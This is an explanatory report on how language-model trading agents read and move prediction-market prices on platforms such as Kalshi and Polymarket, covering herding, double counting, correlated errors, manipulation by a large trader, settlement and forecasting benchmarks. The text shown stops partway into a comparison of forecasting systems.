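# Reflexivity in markets where AI agents learn from prices and also move them

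## How an AI agent reads a market probability and changes it

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi and Polymarket, two large public platforms, offer contracts on elections, inflation figures, wars and many sporting events. When a one-dollar contract sells for 30 cents, most readers take the price to mean that the event has a 30% chance of happening. Many of those readers never trade. Journalists quote the odds, and according to the magazine Asterisk (2026), energy traders and shipping companies were among those who benefited from market forecasts of the 2026 Iran war.

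A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) reads information, decides and acts, here by trading or posting. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) notes that the broker Robinhood has let customers connect such agents to their accounts since May 2026. An agent may take a price as evidence, trade on its conclusion, and so change the price it reads next.

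Reflexivity means that a market price influences the beliefs or events that people take it to measure. The financier George Soros built a theory of booms and busts on it. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026), a study of language models as market forecasters, describes the theory as a loop in which prices shape investors' perceptions, which direct capital, which in turn changes the businesses whose worth the prices should reflect. The loop is easier to study in prediction markets than in share markets because each contract ends in a Yes or a No, and anyone can check the price against that result.

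### Why the price resembles a probability

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, describe the Kalshi market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025, as it stood on 7 May 2025. A trader could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. Buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28 cents, so the best standing bid for Yes was 28 cents and the best standing offer was 32 cents. The order book lists all such standing orders. Kalshi calls the people who post orders makers and the people who accept them takers.

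Even this one market gives several probabilities. Analysts usually take the midpoint between bid and offer, which was 30%. Kalshi's page displayed the price of the last trade, which was 28%. A trader who wanted to buy Yes immediately had to pay 32 cents, which implies 32%.

The way people bet gives a reason to read a market price as a probability. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) considers traders with logarithmic utility, for whom the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to their wealth. Such a trader with wealth y, who believes the event has probability q, will want y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts at price p. The trader buys if q is above p and sells if it is below, and at a given price the number of contracts is proportional to the gap. If wealth is independent of belief, supply equals demand only when the price equals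 the average belief.

The first complication is that when rich and poor traders disagree, the price settles at the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If a trader with $9,000 believes the probability is 30% and a trader with $1,000 believes it is 80%, the price will be 35 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 55%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting may make the price more accurate if traders with a record of good judgement grow richer.

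The price also depends on traders' attitudes to risk. Traders who are more risk-averse than the logarithmic case push the price towards 0 or 1, and less risk-averse traders push it towards 0.50. When beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was typically within one point of the average belief. In principle, the gap can be far wider. The economist Charles Manski showed, as Bürgi and colleagues report, that if risk-neutral traders each stake everything they have, the average belief behind a price p can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p². For a price of 33 cents, that range is 11% to 55%.

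Fees can also make a price differ from the probability, depending on how they are charged. Until April 2025 Kalshi charged takers $0.07 × P(1 − P) per contract, about 1.5 cents at a price of 32 cents, and it now charges makers as well in some markets, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. In the model of *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, equal trading fees on both sides of a contract leave the price equal to the probability, but fees on winnings generally do not.

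Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts and found that the share of events that happened rose broadly in line with the price, but buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Economists call this pattern, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced, the favourite–longshot bias. An agent that reads a 5-cent price on Kalshi as a 5% chance is probably overestimating the probability.

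A price can match traders' average belief without that belief being accurate, and reflexivity affects its accuracy. To justify treating the average belief as a good forecast, Wolfers and Zitzewitz suppose that each trader's belief reflects a private, noisy signal, so that errors tend to cancel in the average. They also note that when traders adjust their beliefs towards the price, those beliefs become less dispersed, which brings the price and the average belief closer together. But traders who only copy the price will match it perfectly without adding any information.

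### How a trade moves the price

In the inflation market, $33.60 would have bought every Yes contract offered at 32 cents and raised the best offer to 33 cents. At that price $3,336 was available, so raising the best offer by another cent would have taken about a hundred times as much. The percentage on Kalshi's page was much easier to move. It followed the last trade, which had been at 28 cents, so buying one contract at 32 cents would have changed it from 28 to 32.

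Price impact, the amount by which a trade of a given size moves the price, depends on which orders are waiting. Many experiments with AI traders avoid this dependence by using an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), from the economist Robin Hanson. A scoring rule pays forecasters according to the probability they gave to what happened. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market in which anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one if they agree to pay the previous forecaster according to the rule. Each participant therefore earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced.

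The same arrangement works as a shop for shares. Let qY and qN be the numbers of Yes and No shares sold so far, and let b be a constant that the operator chooses. Then

price of Yes = exp(qY/b) / (exp(qY/b) + exp(qN/b)),

and a buyer pays the increase in the cost function C = b × ln(exp(qY/b) + exp(qN/b)). Galanis sets b at 100, and so do Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*.

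Suppose nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50, and an agent estimates the event's probability at two in three. To raise the price to 0.667, the agent must buy until exp(qY/100) equals 2, which takes 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 shares. These cost 100 × (ln 3 − ln 2), or $40.55, an average of 58.5 cents a share. If the event happens, the agent collects $69.31, for a profit of $28.77; otherwise it loses the $40.55. By its own estimate, its expected profit is $5.66. If it kept buying until the price reached 0.75, its expected profit would fall to $3.93, because each share beyond 0.667 costs more than the agent thinks it is worth.

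That is why, as Galanis explains, a risk-neutral trader who cares only about the current round moves the price exactly to their own belief. Others can then infer that belief from the price. An agent that sees the price move from 0.50 to 0.667 may infer that somebody with information puts the chance at two in three.

The accuracy of the inference depends on the assumption about how the other party trades. The agents of Begin and colleagues use a rule of thumb, spending a share of their wealth equal to the gap between their confidence and the price. With $100, the same agent would spend $16.67 and leave the price at about 0.58, so an onlooker would underestimate its confidence. The constant b also matters, because with b at 1,000 the purchase of 69.3 shares would move the price only from 0.50 to 0.517.

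### One cycle of an agent

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. The trading cycle they describe, which repeats every 15 to 45 minutes, is a good guide to how such agents work. The software around the model first fetches the current prices, bids, offers and settlement rules, and writes them into the model's prompt together with the agent's cash, open positions and recent results. Other designs add price history. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a tool that returns up to 60 days of it, meant to help the agent judge how far to trust the market. The tool proved no more useful than web search alone, perhaps because the model did not know how to interpret the data.

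The agent then searches the web, where it is likely to see the price again. According to Engadget's *Google has reportedly started to add Polymarket data to News results*, Google News has begun to show Polymarket odds beside ordinary stories. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* describes a partnership with Dow Jones that puts the odds in the Wall Street Journal and Barron's. Some agents search for the odds deliberately. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, runs six research agents on each Kalshi market it considers, and one of the six looks for other forecasters' predictions and prediction-market odds.

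Researchers who want a forecast that isn't influenced by the market price have to keep that price from the system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, barred their system from the websites of the largest prediction markets, and Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, blocked known mirror sites too. Blocking these sites does not in itself keep out news articles that mention the odds.

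The agents of Afifi and colleagues record a current probability estimate at each step, with lists of evidence for and against. In one published run, the agent estimated the chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. It put the chance at 15% as it made its first search, 12% as it opened an encyclopaedia article and 10% as it searched again, then submitted 20%. The meeting did not take place. A quoted market price could easily move an estimate that varies this much.

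To decide whether to trade, the agent compares its estimate with the price it would pay. Zhang and colleagues instruct their agent to check which conditions make each side win, compute the expected profit after fees, and trade only if that profit is positive. On the inflation contract, an agent that estimated a 40% probability would have expected to make 8 cents on a Yes share bought at 32 cents, or 6.5 cents after fees. An agent that estimated 33% would not have traded, because the expected gain of 1 cent was less than the 1.5 cents in fees. Fees and spreads therefore prevent small disagreements from affecting the price.

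Finally, the agent writes notes for its own later use and, in some settings, posts a public comment. A language model has no memory between calls, so in Galanis's markets the software rebuilds the whole prompt each round, including the history of trades and every public comment so far.

When the next cycle begins, the agent's past influence can reach it in four ways. Its own purchase has raised the price, and other traders may have seen the rise and bought too. Articles and search results may quote the new odds, and posts may repeat the agent's comment or argue from it. Only the direct effect of the agent's trades is easy to remove, because the agent has a record of them and, under the LMSR, could calculate exactly how far they moved the price. It has no record of which traders bought because it did, or of which purchase led to the odds a journalist quoted.

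Zhang and colleagues judged their own agents too small to influence prices materially, which is easy to accept for busy markets. But each agent could put up to 15% of its account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. In the earlier Kalshi sample of Bürgi and colleagues, the median contract attracted $8,982 in total stakes, so one agent at its limit would account for a sixth of that. Several agents that reached the same conclusion within the same hour would together account for a larger share.

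### Feedback through beliefs and feedback through events

In feedback through beliefs, the price changes what traders believe and their trades then change the price, while the event's actual probability stays the same. Suppose the agent in the worked trade moved from even odds to two in three because of a report that was twice as likely to appear if the event was coming as if it was not. A blog then mentions that the market stands at 67%. The agent does not recognise that its own purchase produced this figure, and treats it as new evidence as strong as the report. Its odds go from 2:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80, and it buys another 69.3 shares for $51.08, which moves the price to match. The agent has now moved the market twice because of one report, an error known as double counting. When other agents also buy, despite their own information, this is called herding.

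The price may not keep moving in the same direction. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, distinguishes positive feedback, in which a rise attracts trend followers who push the price higher, from negative feedback, in which a rise prompts others to sell. An agent that had read the same report and thought 0.80 was too high would sell, which would lower the price, and it would profit if it was right on average.

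Feedback through events goes further, because the price changes what people or agents do and so changes the chance of the event. Asterisk mentions a contract on whether a US bank would fail by 31 January. In a hypothetical case, a few large purchases lift the odds on such a contract from 5% to 25%. Company treasurers, or the agents that manage cash for them, see the figure and withdraw deposits from the weaker banks, and one of those banks fails. It is equally conceivable that a regulator sees the figure and arranges a loan, and the bank survives. Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence the outcomes they are about, and Alur and colleagues mention it in connection with AI forecasters. Economists have long made a similar observation about share prices, which managers, lenders and regulators use as guidance.

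Feedback through beliefs makes the price wrong, and comparing prices with outcomes over many contracts will reveal the error. This comparison may miss feedback through events, because the price can look very accurate. The bank did fail, so anyone who scores the market later will credit the 25% as an early warning.

### When is the signal worse?

"Worse" can mean at least three things here, and a market can do well on one and badly on another.

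The most familiar measure is distance from the truth. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25. If the true chance in the worked example is two in three, a price of 0.667 has an expected score of 0.222. The double-counted price of 0.80 has an expected score of 0.240, which is worse but still slightly better than always answering 0.50. Galanis instead uses the logarithmic error, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the price gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows the right answer and can measure the distance each time. In a real market, one outcome reveals very little about the price's accuracy, so measuring it requires a long run of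 contracts.

The speed of correction is how quickly an error in the price disappears. If someone pushes a price from 0.667 to 0.80 for no good reason, and a day later it stands at 0.70, three quarters of the error has gone. Real news also moves prices, so the clean way to measure this speed is to push the price in some markets at random and compare them with markets left alone. Feedback through beliefs could slow correction even where the average error is small, because readers who adopt the wrong price have no reason to trade against it.

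Information added per trader is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. The LMSR measures it in money. In the worked trade, when the event occurs, the agent's purchase lowers the logarithmic error from 0.693 to 0.405, and the agent's profit of $28.77 is that improvement multiplied by b. A trader who only repeats what the price already contains should expect to earn nothing. For other markets, Alur and colleagues suggest testing whether the average of an agent's forecast and the market price scores better than the price alone.

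For a group of agents the question is how far their mistakes coincide. If N forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, the effective number that Begin and colleagues use. With ρ at 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. The other ninety add trading volume, which an outsider may easily mistake for evidence.

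## Theory: when learning from a price helps and when it preserves errors

Traders can learn what others know from the price, but a trader who relies on it entirely adds no information to it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied traders who combine the price with their own information. Most of their results are for traders who understand exactly how the price came about. AI agents rarely do, so it matters how much of each result still holds without that understanding.

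### When trading must pool information

The most favourable result for markets comes from *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012). In its model, a few traders each know part of the truth and take turns revising the forecast in a Hanson-style scoring-rule market, as many times as they like. They start from the same prior beliefs, care only about expected profit, and may mislead one another to increase it. Ostrovsky proves that in every equilibrium the price converges to the value that someone with all the traders' information would give the contract, provided the contract is "separable". Roughly, a contract is separable if, whatever uncertain belief the traders might share about its value, at least one of them might hold information that would change that belief.

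The proof relies on arbitrage. If the price stalled at a value that some trader had reason to change, that trader could profit by changing it, in every round. The market operator can lose only a limited sum, which is $69.31 for a Yes/No contract that opens at 0.50 with b at 100, so the profits can't continue forever and the error must eventually end.

Contracts that pay 1 in a single state of the world and 0 in all others are separable, but some other contracts are not. Suppose two traders each see a different one of two fair coin tosses, and a contract pays 1 if the coins match. Whether a trader sees heads or tails, the chance of a match is still 50%. Neither has a reason to trade, so the price stays at 0.50 even though the two traders together know whether the coins match. If both coins are instead known to land heads 60% of the time, a trader who sees heads moves the price to 0.60 and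 one who sees tails moves it to 0.40. The other trader can then infer the first trader's coin from the price and tell whether the two match.

Later work found the theorem less robust than it looks. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that a small change in what traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable. Their remedy is to let traders buy extra signals. As the signals become cheaper, trading in nearly every contract comes to pool information, whatever the traders knew at the start. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) consider traders who can't settle on one probability and dislike that uncertainty. When such traders trade a separable contract, they may fail to pool their information, and the opening price, which an uninformed market maker chose, can affect the final price. They observed the same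 thing in an experimental prediction market.

For AI agents, the hardest assumption to meet is that every trader draws the right conclusion from every price. This requires each trader to know what the others could have known and how they would have acted on it.

### Who pays for the research?

Ostrovsky's traders receive their information free. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, asked what happens when information costs money. The worked trade in the LMSR market shows the problem on a small scale. The first agent to find the report expected to earn $5.66 by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.667. A second agent that finds the same report afterwards expects to earn nothing and has still paid for the search, so it would have done better to read the price instead of searching.

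In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the return on a risky asset has a part that anyone can learn by paying a cost c and a part that nobody can learn. Some traders pay, while the rest see only the price but know from long experience how prices relate to returns. If the price revealed everything the paying traders had learned, each of them would do better to stop paying. But if they all stopped, the price would contain no information, and paying to learn would become profitable again. No equilibrium therefore exists if nothing else affects the price.

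Noise resolves the contradiction. If the supply of the asset varies at random, price readers can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage, and researchers keep an advantage. Traders move between the two groups until both do equally well. At that point

1 − R² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where R² is the squared correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, a measures aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, R² is 0.89. Doubling the cost of research lowers it to 0.78.

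The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes the price less informative at first, but it also makes research more profitable, and enough traders take it up to cancel the loss exactly. This is an argument against worrying about agents that copy prices. The more agents free-ride, the more a researcher can earn, so copying should limit itself. The argument holds only if traders notice that research has become profitable and switch to it, and if copiers know how much a price is worth as evidence, as Grossman and Stiglitz's price readers do.

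Language models should make research cheaper, which in this model makes prices more informative. But Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trading almost stops when research is cheap enough for everybody to do it, because people who hold the same beliefs have little reason to trade.

### Cascades, and what a moving price does to them

Sensible people can also make the same mistake by copying one another. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing that A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51% to 49%, and each person has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels the tip they infer from the first choice, so they fall back on their initial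 belief and go to A too. They would have gone there whatever their own tip had been, so the third person learns nothing from their choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them, and all hundred go to A.

Banerjee calls the damage a "herd externality". By ignoring the tip, the second person deprives everyone further back of it. Before they know their places in the queue, the diners might all agree that the first few must choose without watching anyone.

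Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculate how often this goes wrong. Each person decides whether to adopt something that is worth 1 or 0, with equal chances, and costs 1/2. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, sees what everyone before them did, and tosses a coin when undecided. If the first two people adopt, the third adopts even with an unfavourable signal, and so does everyone after. An information cascade has begun: people's actions no longer depend on their signals. In a long queue, the chance that the cascade is the right one is

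p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

With signals that are right 70% of the time, this comes to 75%, so a long queue of people who watch each other does only slightly better than one person alone. If a hundred people voted on their signals instead, the majority would be wrong less than one time in ten thousand. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is about 0.04%.

Cascades are also easy to break. Everyone can work out that a cascade rests on two or three early signals, so a modest piece of public news may reverse it. If people could see each other's signals as well as their actions, a long enough run of contrary signals would change what they do.

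In both models the choice is all or nothing, and it costs the same however many people have already made it, whereas a market price rises as people buy. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, show that this price adjustment is enough to prevent herding when traders are uncertain only about the effect of some news on the asset's value.

To see why, suppose traders have the 70% signals, and the price starts at 0.50 and always equals the probability that the public evidence supports. One purchase reveals a favourable signal and raises the price to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.84. The third trader has an unfavourable signal, which cancels one of the favourable ones and leaves this trader with an estimate of 0.70. In the adoption model, that estimate is above the fixed cost of 0.50, so the trader adopts as the first two did. In the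 market, it is below the price of 0.84, so the trader sells, which reveals the unfavourable signal to everyone else. A trader with an unfavourable signal will always value the contract below its price, however far the price has moved.

Herding returns when traders are uncertain about more things. If some of them know better than the market whether there has been news at all, they may rationally follow the trend. This does little harm as long as the price moves less in response, reflecting how little information such trades contain. Uncertainty about the quality of traders' information is more serious, because a run of purchases by a few well-informed traders can look the same as a run by many poorly informed traders copying each other. Avery and Zemsky find that herding can then cause large mispricing, though only in the short run.

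That third kind of uncertainty fits a market with AI agents well, because someone who sees ten accounts buy within an hour can't easily tell whether ten researchers reached the same view or one model ran ten times.

Following others is not always an error, as Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, explain in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. Depositors who join a run on an insolvent bank are following people who had real information, and the run disciplines the bank. This kind of herding can bring scattered knowledge into prices faster, but it may also make prices more volatile and push them past the right value. Herding is suboptimal when investors would have earned more by acting on their own information, as Hansen and Lee think was true of many buyers of "meme stocks" in 2021.

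### A model of partial deference

In practice, an agent is likely to give some weight to the price and some to its own estimate. Let h be the weight on the price, so that

belief = (1 − h) × own estimate + h × price.

The agent then trades until it has closed a share L of the gap between the price and its belief. The gap is (1 − h) times the distance from the price to the agent's own estimate, so each trade moves the price by a fraction k = L(1 − h) of that distance. If the estimate is correct, each trade multiplies the price's error by 1 − k.

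Deference also has a benefit. Suppose that the estimates are right on average but each contains an independent error with variance σ². A trade keeps 1 − k of the old price error and adds k times the new estimate's error. In the long run, the variance V of the price must therefore satisfy V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives

V = σ² × k / (2 − k).

The table below takes L as 0.2. For the last column, each estimate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

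| Weight on price (h) | k | Left of a 10-point error after ten trades | Trades needed to halve an error | Long-run standard deviation of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.1 points | 3 | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3.5 points | 7 | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 8.2 points | 34 | 1.0 point |
| 1 | 0 | 10 points | never | the price does not move |

Agents that put 90% of the weight on the price take about eleven times as long to remove half of an error as agents that ignore it. But they make the price more than three times as steady. This steadiness matters even more when traders push the price all the way to their beliefs, as risk-neutral traders do under the LMSR. L is then 1, and if nobody defers to the price, it equals the last trader's estimate, including all of that estimate's error.

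Which effect matters more depends on how fast the true probability changes. If it shifts at random by about one point between trades, the typical error of the price is 3.6 points with h at 0, 3.1 at 0.5 and 5.0 at 0.9, so moderate deference does best. If it shifts by only a tenth of a point, the errors are 3.3, 2.3 and 1.1 points, so heavy deference does best. A contract on next year's inflation probably resembles the slow case on most days and the fast case in the minutes after new figures come out.

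The weight an agent should give the price also depends on what the price already contains. If the price averages nine independent estimates as good as the agent's own, the agent should give it a weight of 0.9, but that is far too much if the same price reflects one careless purchase.

### Deference when somebody pushes the price

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated what happens when a rich trader with a mistaken belief, a "whale", enters such a market. They had a real case in mind. In 2024 one French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised his odds. In the simulation, 100 bettors trade over 100 rounds on an election whose true standing drifts at random. In the version with herding, each bettor updates a valuation V by the rule

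new V = (1 − h) × ((1 − s) × (M − b) + s × V) + h × price.

M is a fresh noisy signal of the truth, b is the bettor's bias, and s is stubbornness, the weight the bettor gives to their previous view. When s and b are both zero, this is the deference rule above.

The whale values the contract 10 points too high and never learns. Smart and colleagues show that, without herding, the price settles too high by the whale's misjudgement times its share of all the money. A whale with 40% of the money would therefore keep the price 4 points too high. In their simulations, a whale needed roughly that share to cause a meaningful error, which is a lot of money in a busy market but not very much in a small one.

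They then gave the whale 30% of the money and varied h from 0 to 1. Small and moderate herding barely slowed the price's recovery, but very strong herding slowed it and made the price oscillate. Their algebra shows that the error dies out when the wealth-weighted average of h + (1 − h)s across bettors is below 1. Any market meets this condition if some of the money belongs to bettors who are neither wholly deferential nor wholly stubborn.

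The weak effect of moderate herding seems to conflict with the table, where h at 0.5 doubles the time to halve an error. A likely reason is that their simulated price changes each round in proportion to net demand divided by the total volume of orders. When every bettor defers, all orders shrink together and the ratio stays much the same. Under the LMSR, however, smaller orders move the price less. In their simplified equations, which leave out the division by volume, herding slows correction much as the deference model predicts. The weak effect may therefore not carry over to an automated market maker.

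It also doesn't cover agents that make the same mistakes, because the bettors' signals have independent errors. In a separate test without herding, Smart and colleagues gave all the bettors a bias in the same direction, and the error in the price grew with the bias.

### One news item, five buyers

Deference means trusting the price too much to correct it. Double counting is a different error, and it compounds when several agents share a source. Suppose five agents read the same news item, which, like the report in the earlier example, should double the odds once. The price starts at 0.50. Each agent in turn assumes the current price doesn't yet reflect the news, doubles the odds, and buys until the price matches its new estimate.

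| Agent | Odds after its purchase | Price | Cost of 69.3 shares | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.67 | $40.55 | $5.66 |
| 2 | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | $51.08 | −$4.87 |
| 3 | 8 : 1 | 0.89 | $58.78 | −$12.57 |
| 4 | 16 : 1 | 0.94 | $63.60 | −$17.39 |
| 5 | 32 : 1 | 0.97 | $66.33 | −$20.12 |

The right price is 0.67 throughout. The costs are for an LMSR market with b = 100, and the last column uses the true chance of two in three. By the third purchase, the price has an expected Brier score of 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.50. By the fifth, the score is 0.31.

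Each agent here has applied the rule for updating odds correctly but to the wrong starting point, without copying another agent or ignoring its own information. The second agent needed to know whether the price of 0.67 already reflected the news, which depends on when the item came out, who had read it and what the price was beforehand. The current price alone gives no indication of this, but a price history with exact times would help.

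If the five agents had read five independent items of the same strength, 0.97 would have been the right price, yet the trades, prices and sums paid would have been the same. We therefore can't tell from trades alone whether a rise is justified. This is the simplest form of Avery and Zemsky's uncertainty about the quality of information.

Deferring to the price slowed correction in the previous model, but here it would prevent the error. If agents two to five had trusted the price completely, it would have stayed at 0.67. Instructing agents to rely less on the market could therefore make this error worse while speeding up the correction of others.

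### What adding agents cannot remove

Even agents that never see the price can be wrong together, because they have read the same articles or learned from the same training data. Suppose that N agents make errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each rσ². So

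variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

The average of M independent agents would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives N / (1 + (N − 1)r), the effective number of forecasters from the previous section, with r in place of ρ. The same variance can also be written as

(1 − r)σ² / N + rσ².

The first part shrinks as agents join, but the second doesn't depend on N, so the effective number of agents can never exceed 1/r. If each agent's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and r is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average error is 7.4 points with ten agents and 7.1 with a million. With r at 0.7, about what Begin and colleagues measured among copies of one model, ten agents are equivalent to 1.37 independent ones, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 1.43.

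The formula describes a plain average, but a market weights traders by their money and takes their trades one after another, so Begin and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for markets. Unequal wealth makes the market's average less reliable. If one trader holds 40% of the money and a hundred others share the rest equally, the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs is only about as reliable as that of six equally rich traders, even if all the errors are independent.

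Shared errors also undo most of the benefit of deference. In the deference model with 10-point errors, raising h from 0 to 0.9 reduced the price's long-run standard deviation from 3.3 points to 1.0. If half of each estimate's error variance instead comes from a persistent mistake that all the agents share, the same change in h reduces the standard deviation only from 7.5 points to 7.1. The price is steady around the wrong value, and the agents still take eleven times as long to correct it if someone pushes it further away.

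Agreement among agents can be useful, though. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each agent's trade into a corrective component, proportional to the gap between price and fundamental value, and a remainder. If an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective component is the buying that responds to the $20 gap. The remainder might be a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. When agents share the corrective component, the price reaches fundamental value sooner. When they share the remainder, adding agents still can't reduce its variance below r times that of a single agent. A high correlation between agents' trades is therefore a problem only when the agents agree about something other than the value, or are all wrong about the value.

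### Does settlement correct the price?

The main argument against all these worries is that a prediction-market contract eventually pays 1 or 0. Someone who buys an overpriced stock may still profit by selling it to a more optimistic buyer, and in principle this can continue for years, but trading in a contract ends when it settles. Whoever holds an overpriced contract at that point loses money on average, and whoever sold it gains.

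In the five-agent example, the four agents that double-counted the news lose an expected $54.95 between them. A trader who recognises the error and sells until the price is back at 0.67 expects to gain the same amount. In Smart and colleagues' simulations, a whale's presence also raised the returns of well-informed bettors. Over many contracts, money should pass from agents that misread prices to agents that read them well, and the second group should gain influence.

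Traders correct a wrong price most reliably when settlement is near. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and is worth 60. The buyer expects to make 10 cents whether the event resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond paying 4% would earn more, at much lower risk. The problem is worse for likely events. If a contract is priced at 90 cents, is worth 95, and settles in two years, its expected return is 5.6% in total, or about 2.7% a year. A trader who can get 4% elsewhere would not buy until the price fell below 88 cents, so the price could stay up to seven cents too low without anyone having a reason to correct it.

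Buying an underpriced cheap contract also earns a higher return than selling an overpriced one. A contract that sells for 0.05 and is worth 0.10 doubles the buyer's money on average, while one that sells for 0.10 and is worth 0.05 offers its seller the same 2.7% a year, because betting against it ties up 90 cents. Cheap contracts therefore attract buyers more easily than sellers, and prices for distant events drift towards 50%. Maresca cites Page and Clemen's study of 1,787 markets on the Intrade exchange, which found that prices were fairly accurate close to settlement and clearly biased towards 50% further ahead.

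Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Maresca tested the effect of such interest in simulated markets with language-model traders and a known true probability. Moving settlement from four days away to two years away added only 0.72 percentage points of pricing error, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Participation fell far more, with the share of traders' wealth in the market dropping from 75% to 17%. Paying interest brought that share back to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. The small pricing error is encouraging, but the agents gave up no real return by holding a position. They also had the same information at both horizons, whereas traders in a real market usually know less about distant events.

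Fees can stop deferential agents from correcting price errors. An agent that puts a weight of 0.9 on the price, and whose own estimate is 10 points above it, believes the contract is only 1 point too cheap. That would not cover the 1.5-cent fee in the inflation market, so the agent would not trade. At that fee, such an agent acts only on price errors above 15 points, compared with 1.5 points for an agent that ignores the price. Errors shrank slowly in the table for the deference model, but with fees, errors below the threshold don't shrink at all unless a less deferential trader enters the market. Field experiments on real markets can measure how long that takes.

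Settlement also does not correct for feedback through events. Contracts pay according to what happened, whatever the cause, so a trader whose purchases helped start a bank run is paid in full when the bank fails.

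## Forecasting benchmarks: how much AI forecasts depend on the market price

An agent that puts nearly all its weight on the market price, as in the deference model, will forecast about as well as the market. Its record will look good, but other traders will learn almost nothing from its trades. Readers of a benchmark of AI forecasts therefore need to know whether the forecasters saw a price and, if so, what information they added to it.

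### A frozen price with every market question

ForecastBench, a widely used public benchmark, releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from the forecasting platforms Polymarket, Manifold (where traders use play money), Metaculus (where people submit forecasts without trading) and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half ask whether a figure in a public dataset, such as a share price or a temperature, will be higher on a later date. Each platform question comes with a "freeze value", the market price (or, on Metaculus, the community's forecast) when the organisers drew up the question. Developers may put this value in their system's prompt.

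Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reports results on the Brier Index, which turns the Brier score into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Scores well above 50 can still be easy to get. Only about one in eight of the market questions in Murphy's sample resolved Yes, so answering 12.5% every time would have scored about 67.

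Since March 2026, ForecastBench's official leaderboard has adjusted the index for difficulty. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the frozen price from the forecaster's squared error and adds a constant. A system that copies the price therefore gets the same adjusted score on every question, and it can do better only by moving away from the price in the right direction. Two systems that submit the same forecast still get the same score, even if one copied the price and the other worked out its forecast from the news.

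### Copying the price is hard to beat

Murphy compared leading systems on 200 market questions from the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025. All of the systems had the frozen price in the prompt. Murphy's own system runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a search agent five times per question and combines the answers. The baseline used no language model and submitted the frozen price.

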